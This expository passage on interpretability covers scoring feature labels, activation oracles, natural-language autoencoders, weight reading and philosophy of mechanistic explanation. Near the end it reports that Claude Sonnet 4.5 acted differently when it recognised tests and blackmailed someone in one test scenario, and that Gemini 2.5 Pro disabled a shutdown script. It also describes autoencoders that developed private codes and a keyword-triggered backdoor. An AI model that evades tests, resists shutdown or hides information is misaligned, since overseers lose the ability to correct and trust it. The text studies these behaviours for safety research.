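This doesn't mean the language models were counting marks. When Chen changed the tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the score of a Llama model that had judged many of the labels hardly changed. In another test, with passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it used the real labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled, so the labels do carry information. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how shuffled labels, and rules that ignore the labels, would score on the same passages.

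Even a fair test can give a high score to a label that is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on mentions of Paris, but its label is "cities". If one in 50 ordinary passages mentions a city, someone using the label to predict where the feature is active would pick every active passage and wrongly pick only 2% of the others. The label's balanced accuracy would be 0.99, almost as high as the correct label's.

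*From Input to Output* (2026) has a better test for this. A language model uses the label to write new prompts that should activate the feature, and others on closely related subjects that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

If only one in ten of the new prompts about cities mentions Paris, $A$ is 0.1. Even if the feature stays inactive on every prompt about villages and countries, so that $B$ is 1, the score is 0.18. A label such as "Paris in winter" is too narrow. The feature activates on every prompt that should activate it, but it also activates on the related prompts about Paris in summer, so $B$ and the score are both zero.

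Some labels are so vague that a scorer could make them fit almost anything. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to screen labels, with instructions to be wary of "things", "important words", "context words" and long comma-separated lists. A list is acceptable only if its items all share one property.

### What activates a part and what the part does

All these scores concern the inputs that activate a part, but a functional label should also describe the part's effect. The hand edit that turned smiling emoticons into surprised ones changed only what the subcomponent writes, so any label based on activating text, such as "first character of an emoticon", would have kept the same score even though the subcomponent's effect on the output had changed.

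Adding the tokens that the model predicts when a part is active, as Gemini's instructions did, helps only partly, because other parts are active at the same time and may be responsible for those predictions. To find out whether the part itself is responsible, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on the output.

*From Input to Output* therefore calls for three separately scored descriptions of each feature: what activates it, which tokens become more likely when researchers strengthen it, and how the two are related. The output score includes a penalty for tokens that the description wrongly lists as more likely, which again discourages broad labels. A feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas and raises the probability of "Austin" would need both facts in its description.

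In a model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues, six subcomponents are enough to predict "his" after "The prince lost". Four of them carry information forward from "prince". These four are active in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones, so "male" would be a natural label with a few exceptions. But when the researchers ran "The princess lost" with only the six subcomponents, the model still predicted "his". It may be that "his" is the default and other subcomponents override it for women. If so, the four subcomponents' activity in female contexts is part of their function rather than an exception to it. The evidence is thin because such small sets leave out much of what the model does.

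### The odd one out

Poor labels can make good parts look bad, so researchers also want a test that needs no label. One such test is intruder detection, in which a language model tries to pick out the one passage in a set that doesn't activate the part. Cao and colleagues used it to compare pieces of weight matrices, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) provides a version for sparse autoencoders.

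If a part has two unrelated jobs and is equally often active for each, four random examples will all come from the same job only one time in eight. Half the time, three will come from one job and one from the other, leaving two odd ones out. A low score can therefore mean that a part mixes several jobs. A high score shows only that the examples have something in common, which may be unrelated to what the part does.

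Bushnaq and colleagues used this test to compare their subcomponents with transcoder features. At first they counted a subcomponent as active whenever its causal importance was above zero. Raising the threshold to 0.1 greatly improved the scores. The subcomponents then did about as well as transcoders trained to imitate each layer separately, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

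The 0.1 threshold seems fair, because dropping subcomponents with an importance below it raised the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. Those weak cases therefore contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions. The transcoders in the comparison also keep only their largest activations. But the result covers subcomponents only when their importance is above the threshold. The same limit applies to the labels, because Gemini received only examples above it.

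When Bushnaq and colleagues looked at individual subcomponents by hand, they found several labels that were wrong or incomplete:

- Two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the words are. The automatic labels missed this, perhaps because Gemini was looking for something in the words.
- One MLP subcomponent matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other things. Its label left this out.
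- Another label was tied to mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but the subcomponent is sometimes slightly active outside it.

One subcomponent in the bracket circuit could not be named. It is active on short stretches of text and seems to mark everything between an opening sign and a closing one, but the researchers couldn't work out which signs. Either the right examples would show which ones, or the model groups these signs in a way that people don't.

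Other parts may have a function but no subject matter. Removing one subcomponent in the last attention layer ruined the prediction of the closing bracket, while removing all the others that the layer contributed to this circuit lowered the bracket's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think that this subcomponent helps set the typical size of the model's activations. "Keeps activations at their usual size" would be a good functional label, but nobody could find it by looking for what the passages have in common. An instruction to return eight words for every subcomponent will produce a label in these cases too, so it is important to check the labels separately.

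### Asking a model about activations

Some researchers skip the search for parts and train a language model to describe activations in words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The oracle usually begins as a copy of the model it will study. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's input at placeholder tokens, add a question in ordinary language, and train the oracle on examples with known answers.

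*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training on about a million examples for each of four models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. For a Qwen model with eight billion weights, this took ten hours on a single high-end chip. The study's tests used activations from halfway through the model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a newer recipe that inserts activations from every layer.

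Researchers check an oracle by asking it about things they already know and by testing it on fine-tuned versions of the original model, which it did not see in training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. The paper also found that an oracle's stated confidence is almost no guide to whether its answer is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations.

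A natural-language autoencoder gives a general description instead of answering a question. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and, independently, Chalnev proposed the method. One language model, the verbalizer, turns a vector of activations $h$ into a description in English. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the error small:

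$$\text{reward}=-\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder with English in place of the dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both models first learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text, because training was otherwise unstable. The descriptions therefore start out as accounts of the text's content, which may differ from what the model being studied does with it.

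If a description only repeats the text, another language model could write it without seeing any activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore looks for information that the model doesn't give when asked. One test uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers ask Qwen3-8B to name the writer's native language, wording the question 32 ways and giving the model either the essay or descriptions of its own activations on the essay.

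A description can allow accurate reconstruction without being true. Chalnev could identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates from its description 95.7% of the time, but took this as evidence that the cycle from activation to description and back works, not that the descriptions are good. Ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 1,024 candidates, so if the verbalizer and reconstructor used ten pairs of interchangeable words as a code, the choice of word in each pair could identify the activation even if every sentence were false.

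*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports experiments in an artificial setting where the researchers knew what was true. Verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Two obvious changes to the training failed to prevent this. Descriptions can also score well by getting the gist right, which leaves their individual claims untested.

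There is some evidence that the descriptions track the activations themselves. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, made new activations by adding and subtracting those for different words, as in the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. The autoencoders also worked without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of their four models, and quality dropped noticeably only for the largest.

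Neither method labels parts by itself, because each describes a whole state or answers a question about it. But the two approaches can be combined, as in *SAEVerbalizer*, which generates a label from the direction a dictionary feature writes, without needing passages that activate the feature. A label from a model that has learned to describe states still needs an independent test of what the feature does.

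### Reading the weights as text

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could identify which game a small network plays from its weights, written out as numbers. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled.

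Much of this success came from the first layer. The networks receive the game as a ten-by-ten grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If one of these never appears in a square, training leaves the weights from that input small. The first layer's weights therefore map where things appear, and people can recognise the games from a simple picture of those weights.

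Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on games whose rules the map doesn't reveal. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid has to dodge shots from a spaceship and land on it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly but didn't notice that the ship was firing, and called the game Frogger every time. These names would probably pass a test of where objects appear but fail a test of what the player's actions do.

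The results were very different for a network that Astra itself had written to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle returns a ball. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated this network into a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. This time they could use Python to analyse the weights, but not to run the network, so the comparison with the trained networks isn't exact. Still, it suggests that reading weights is much easier when someone has built a network from separate parts.

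Astra was better at detecting that a language model had a fault than at identifying the fault. Goworek and colleagues gave it two small models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. When they had mixed the gibberish examples in throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all ten attempts but never found the keyword. Instead, it pointed to some rare tokens whose weights had changed, which were probably traces of the gibberish. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, similarly finds that current models lack the precision to repair faults in a network without doing other damage.

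*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) more clearly separates finding structure from naming it. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, each with about 125,000 weights, but no tools or class names. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Opus found two groups in its output weights and correctly named them vehicles and animals.

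Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which does not change how the network recognises pictures. Opus found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes by their usual order in CIFAR-10. It mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

Another classifier sorted satellite images by land type with 99.57% accuracy. Opus correctly found a feature for dark green that favoured the fifth output. That output stands for trees, but Opus misidentified the network as an animal classifier and labelled the output "frog". It reported 70% confidence in its interpretation of the images.

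Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and 125,000 weights may be too many for any reader to follow by hand. But the mistake shows how a wrong name can fit good evidence. The feature does respond to green and raise the fifth output, so tests of those two facts would support "frog" as well as "trees". Showing the network a picture of a frog and a picture of a forest would be a much better test, because the result would depend on which name is right.

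## Explanation without labelled parts

Opus 5.5 labelled a tree detector "frog", but the detector was a real part of the network and a better name for it existed. Some philosophers and researchers think that many systems have no parts to name, or far too many for anyone to understand, so they look for explanations that don't depend on naming parts.

### Units that all do the same thing

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book describes how biologists divide systems into working parts, but it doesn't claim that this always succeeds. The opening chapters, beginning with *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, explain why scientists try it first. People can keep track of only a few interacting variables, and interactions quickly increase how many numbers a theory needs. For example, to predict the genetic make-up of a population from ten genes with two variants each, we need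 ten numbers if parents pass on the genes independently, but 1,023 if the genes are linked.

The same problem arises when we remove attention heads from a language model. If the effects of removing ten heads add up, ten experiments are enough to predict the effect of removing any group of them, but if every group can have its own effect, we need 1,023.

Later in the book, Bechtel and Richardson treat connectionist networks as mechanisms that we can explain without giving each component a task. All the units do the same simple arithmetic, and a single unit need not carry out any step we could name. We explain what the network does by the pattern of connections between its units.

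A Hopfield network, the early model of memory, is a good example. Each unit has the value 1 or −1 and a connection to every other unit. To store a pattern $p$, we set the weight between two units to the product of their values in the pattern:

$$w_{ij}=p_i\,p_j$$

The units then update one at a time. Each one multiplies the other units' values by the weights, adds up the products, and switches to 1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. Suppose four units store (1, 1, −1, −1) and we start them at (−1, 1, −1, −1), with the first value wrong. The first unit's sum is 3, so it switches to 1. The other three values already match the signs of their sums, so the network has recovered the stored pattern.

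We can explain why such a network always settles without knowing what any unit represents. Let $s_i$ be the current value of unit $i$, and define the network's energy as

$$E=-\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j$$

Every switch lowers the energy, in this case from 0 to −6. The network has finitely many states, so it can't keep switching forever. This holds for networks of any size, and a diagram of labelled units wouldn't show it, because all the units would have the same label.

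But if the network stores several patterns, its weights are a sum with one term for each pattern, as in the four-weight network, and we could still label each term.

Sometimes a system seems to have no working parts because we expect the wrong ones. Tim van Gelder held that James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, doesn't work through components with separate tasks. As Bechtel describes it, two arms swing outwards when the engine speeds up, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down. A computer program for the same job might measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a correction, but the governor's parts don't match these steps. Bechtel replies that the arms, linkage and valve plainly do different jobs, but that we have to discover those jobs by studying the governor. A language model might likewise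 have no part for carrying the one and still have parts that help it add.

### Parts that depend on their context

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in neuroscience use neither. These explanations rely on the overall shape of a network and on how its activity changes over time.

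The overall shape of a network can be very informative. Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* discusses an example from the philosopher Charles Rathkopf. A disease spreads fast if people mostly meet their neighbours but short chains of contacts connect everyone. We can predict this from statistics about the pattern of contacts, without knowing anything about the individuals. However, we couldn't use those statistics to work out who infected a particular person. Similarly, we couldn't use statistics about a language model's wiring to work out whether it used "Texas" to reach "Austin".

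Burnston points out that such critics, whom he calls holists, don't deny that brains have parts, or that dividing a system into parts sometimes explains what it does. They think this fails when the parts interact in complex ways. He reconstructs their reasoning roughly like this:

1. We can divide a system into working parts only if each part has a function that we can state with little reference to the rest of the system.
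2. In a complex system, what a part does depends on the context, on its interactions with other parts and on its place in the network.
3. So we can't divide a complex system into working parts.
4. Mechanistic explanation requires such a division.
5. So complex systems need another kind of explanation.

Burnston accepts the second and fourth steps but rejects the first, which he calls atomism. In his view, a system is decomposable if we can say what each part does in a given context, and if different parts change their functions in different ways as the context changes.

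Burnston's main example is area MT, a region of the visual cortex that textbooks associate with motion. In one study, 94% of its cells responded to both motion and depth. Its activity predicts animals' judgements of depth, and researchers can alter those judgements by stimulating the area. Burnston sees no single label that would cover both functions and still distinguish MT from other visual areas. But we can say that MT represents depth in certain contexts, whether or not the object is moving.

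Another of Burnston's examples is less convincing. Monkeys used the same cells in the motor cortex to reach for a target and, through an implanted electrode, to move a cursor on a screen. The timing of the cells' signals relative to a background rhythm differed reliably between the two tasks. Burnston concludes that the cells had two functions, moving the arm and moving the cursor. But the researchers had chosen cells involved in reaching and connected them to the cursor, so both labels were bound to be true. Like the label "Donkey Kong" for a transistor, these labels name a task without describing what the cells contribute to it.

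The same reasoning applies to polysemantic units. Suppose unit A is active on both academic citations and Korean text, while B is active only on citations and C only on Korean. In the next layer, one unit detects citations by checking whether A + B is greater than 1, and another detects Korean by checking whether A + C is greater than 1:

| Text | A | B | C | A + B | A + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
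| Citation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Korean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A holist would say that A has no function of its own, because its effect depends on B and C, and would conclude that the layer has no working parts. Burnston would say that A helps detect citations in one context and Korean in the other. Both labels are predictive, because removing A would stop the next layer from detecting either kind of text. We could also label A and B together as "citation". *Emergence in the brain, Part II* raises the similar possibility that two or more brain regions might carry out a basic function together although none has a well-defined function alone.

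Context-dependent labels could become too easy to produce. If every prompt counts as a new context, we can label any unit on any prompt, but the labels don't help us predict anything. Burnston answers that researchers have to discover which changes in context alter a part's function. "Helps detect Korean" is a useful label for A only if it holds for Korean recipes as well as Korean news.

Burnston also admits that a part's function might depend on so many earlier events that we could never finish describing its context. In a transformer, those events go back no further than the prompt, because each layer depends only on earlier layers and the tokens so far. But a label that requires us to specify the whole prompt and every earlier activation would be useless in practice.

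Silberstein and Chemero would object that this stretches the idea of a mechanism too far. A sequel, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, argues that if mechanistic explanation no longer requires decomposition and localisation, it may not differ from any other causal explanation. Burnston avoids this problem by keeping decomposition as a requirement. He shows that complexity doesn't rule it out, but he doesn't claim that every complex system can be decomposed. We still need experiments to find out whether a trained network can be.

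### Explaining the training instead of the network

Describing how to train a network takes much less space than describing the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They propose explaining networks by their architecture, their learning rule and the loss that training minimises. They also recommend that neuroscientists study how brains develop and learn instead of trying to describe what brains have learned.

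Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and Lillicrap and Kording attribute this partly to the enormous number of possible Go games.

The number of possible games can't be the whole reason. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go. Yet a player can win from any winnable position by following one rule, which is to leave an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary.

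Lillicrap and Kording make a better argument from knowledge of the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No short principle implies these facts, so any system that knows them has to store them. A short description of such a system therefore can't reproduce everything the system does.

This rules out a short replacement for the network, but a functional diagram doesn't have to replace the network. Coltheart's reading diagram predicts the effects of brain damage, even though it lists no words and couldn't be used alone to read a page. Similarly, "stores which sport an athlete plays" could correctly label part of a language model even if the list of athletes is very long.

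Explaining a network by how it was trained can help us predict how a different network would turn out. For example, we can expect more superposition if features are rarer, and more clearly separated parts if training penalizes long connections. We couldn't predict this from a labelled diagram of one finished network.

The same training recipe can produce different networks from different random starting weights, and we can't learn from it which information a network used for a particular answer. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that one part of the recipe, the training data, can't be described compactly.

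Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out a compact description of a trained network. They think a useful one would let us write a powerful network without training it. GPT-6 Astra's handwritten network for Breakout came close to this for a simple game. Recognising thousands of kinds of object is much harder, because a handwritten network would need all the knowledge that training normally supplies.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

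In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) apply a similar argument to language models. The weights of an advanced model can fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. Explaining the whole model in a paragraph would therefore require compressing it by a factor of about a billion. They argue that if this were possible, nobody would have needed such a large model.

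As with Go and balloons, this is a good reason not to expect a short account of everything a model does, but it doesn't count against an account of one operation or one answer. For example, a paragraph can explain how a sparse model chooses the right quotation mark, even though the model does many other things.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a short account keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, where safety problems often arise. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to perform a certain task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In another study, a unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tested it on a different collection of sentences.

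These failures show that researchers need to test labels on varied inputs. But a label sometimes helps them find an exception, as it did with the sparse model's mistakes on long nested lists.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also observe that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this to mean that individual components reveal much less than the organisation between them. But it could also mean that other layers can do the same work. That wouldn't make a label for the removed layer's function wrong, just as each kidney filters blood even though a person can live with only one.

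Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many units. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to manipulate. Its patterns have names too, so Hendrycks and Hiscott aren't against labels in general. They doubt that researchers can explain a large model by building up from small components, and they suggest planning on the assumption that this won't succeed. Their claim that interpretability had produced almost no returns dates from May 2025, before Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped "np" and "pd". That swap was a success, but the model was too small to resolve Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt about large models.

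### Judging explanations by their use

In November 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a practical goal, finding a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

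The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company tested it for harmful behaviour and found none. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction $v$ associated with being tested. They then subtracted some amount $\alpha$ of that direction while the model ran:

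$$h'=h-\alpha v$$

With this change, the model behaved badly in about 8% of cases. The researchers understood very little of how Sonnet worked, but they learned that the original test results were misleading. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple direction.

In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. This explanation correctly predicted the effect of a new instruction, and a labelled diagram of the model's parts might not have helped much.

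The team also supervised a project on models trained to reason step by step, which often write "Wait" and go back over their work. An ordinary model could do this fairly well once someone had written "Wait" for it, but it was bad at deciding when to do so. The researchers therefore let the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The result divides the skill into the ability to reconsider and the ability to decide when to do so, which Cummins would have called a functional analysis, but it does not locate either ability in a particular set of weights.

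Nanda's team reports that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a representation of whether the model knows facts about a person or place. The team stopped prioritizing them because they often did worse than simpler methods when the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and can't rule out that it will work. The interviewer Robert Wiblin put Nanda's view more bluntly, writing that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

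In later work, ordinary training with enough examples did better than editing the emoticon subcomponent by hand, much as Nanda's team would have expected. But the successful swap of "np" and "pd" is the kind of evidence the team asks for, because the team accepts predicting an intervention's effect as a proxy task. Researchers who want labels can therefore adopt the team's standard and still look for labels.

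*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises this turn for judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen measurement, because a measurement can improve for the wrong reason. Nanda's team gives its own example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

Even the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 has this problem. Several directions stopped the model from saying it was being tested, but not all of them made it more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Some might have removed only the words, while others might have changed how the model treated the situation. We can't tell which from the missing words alone, and calling all of them "awareness of being tested" would hide the difference.
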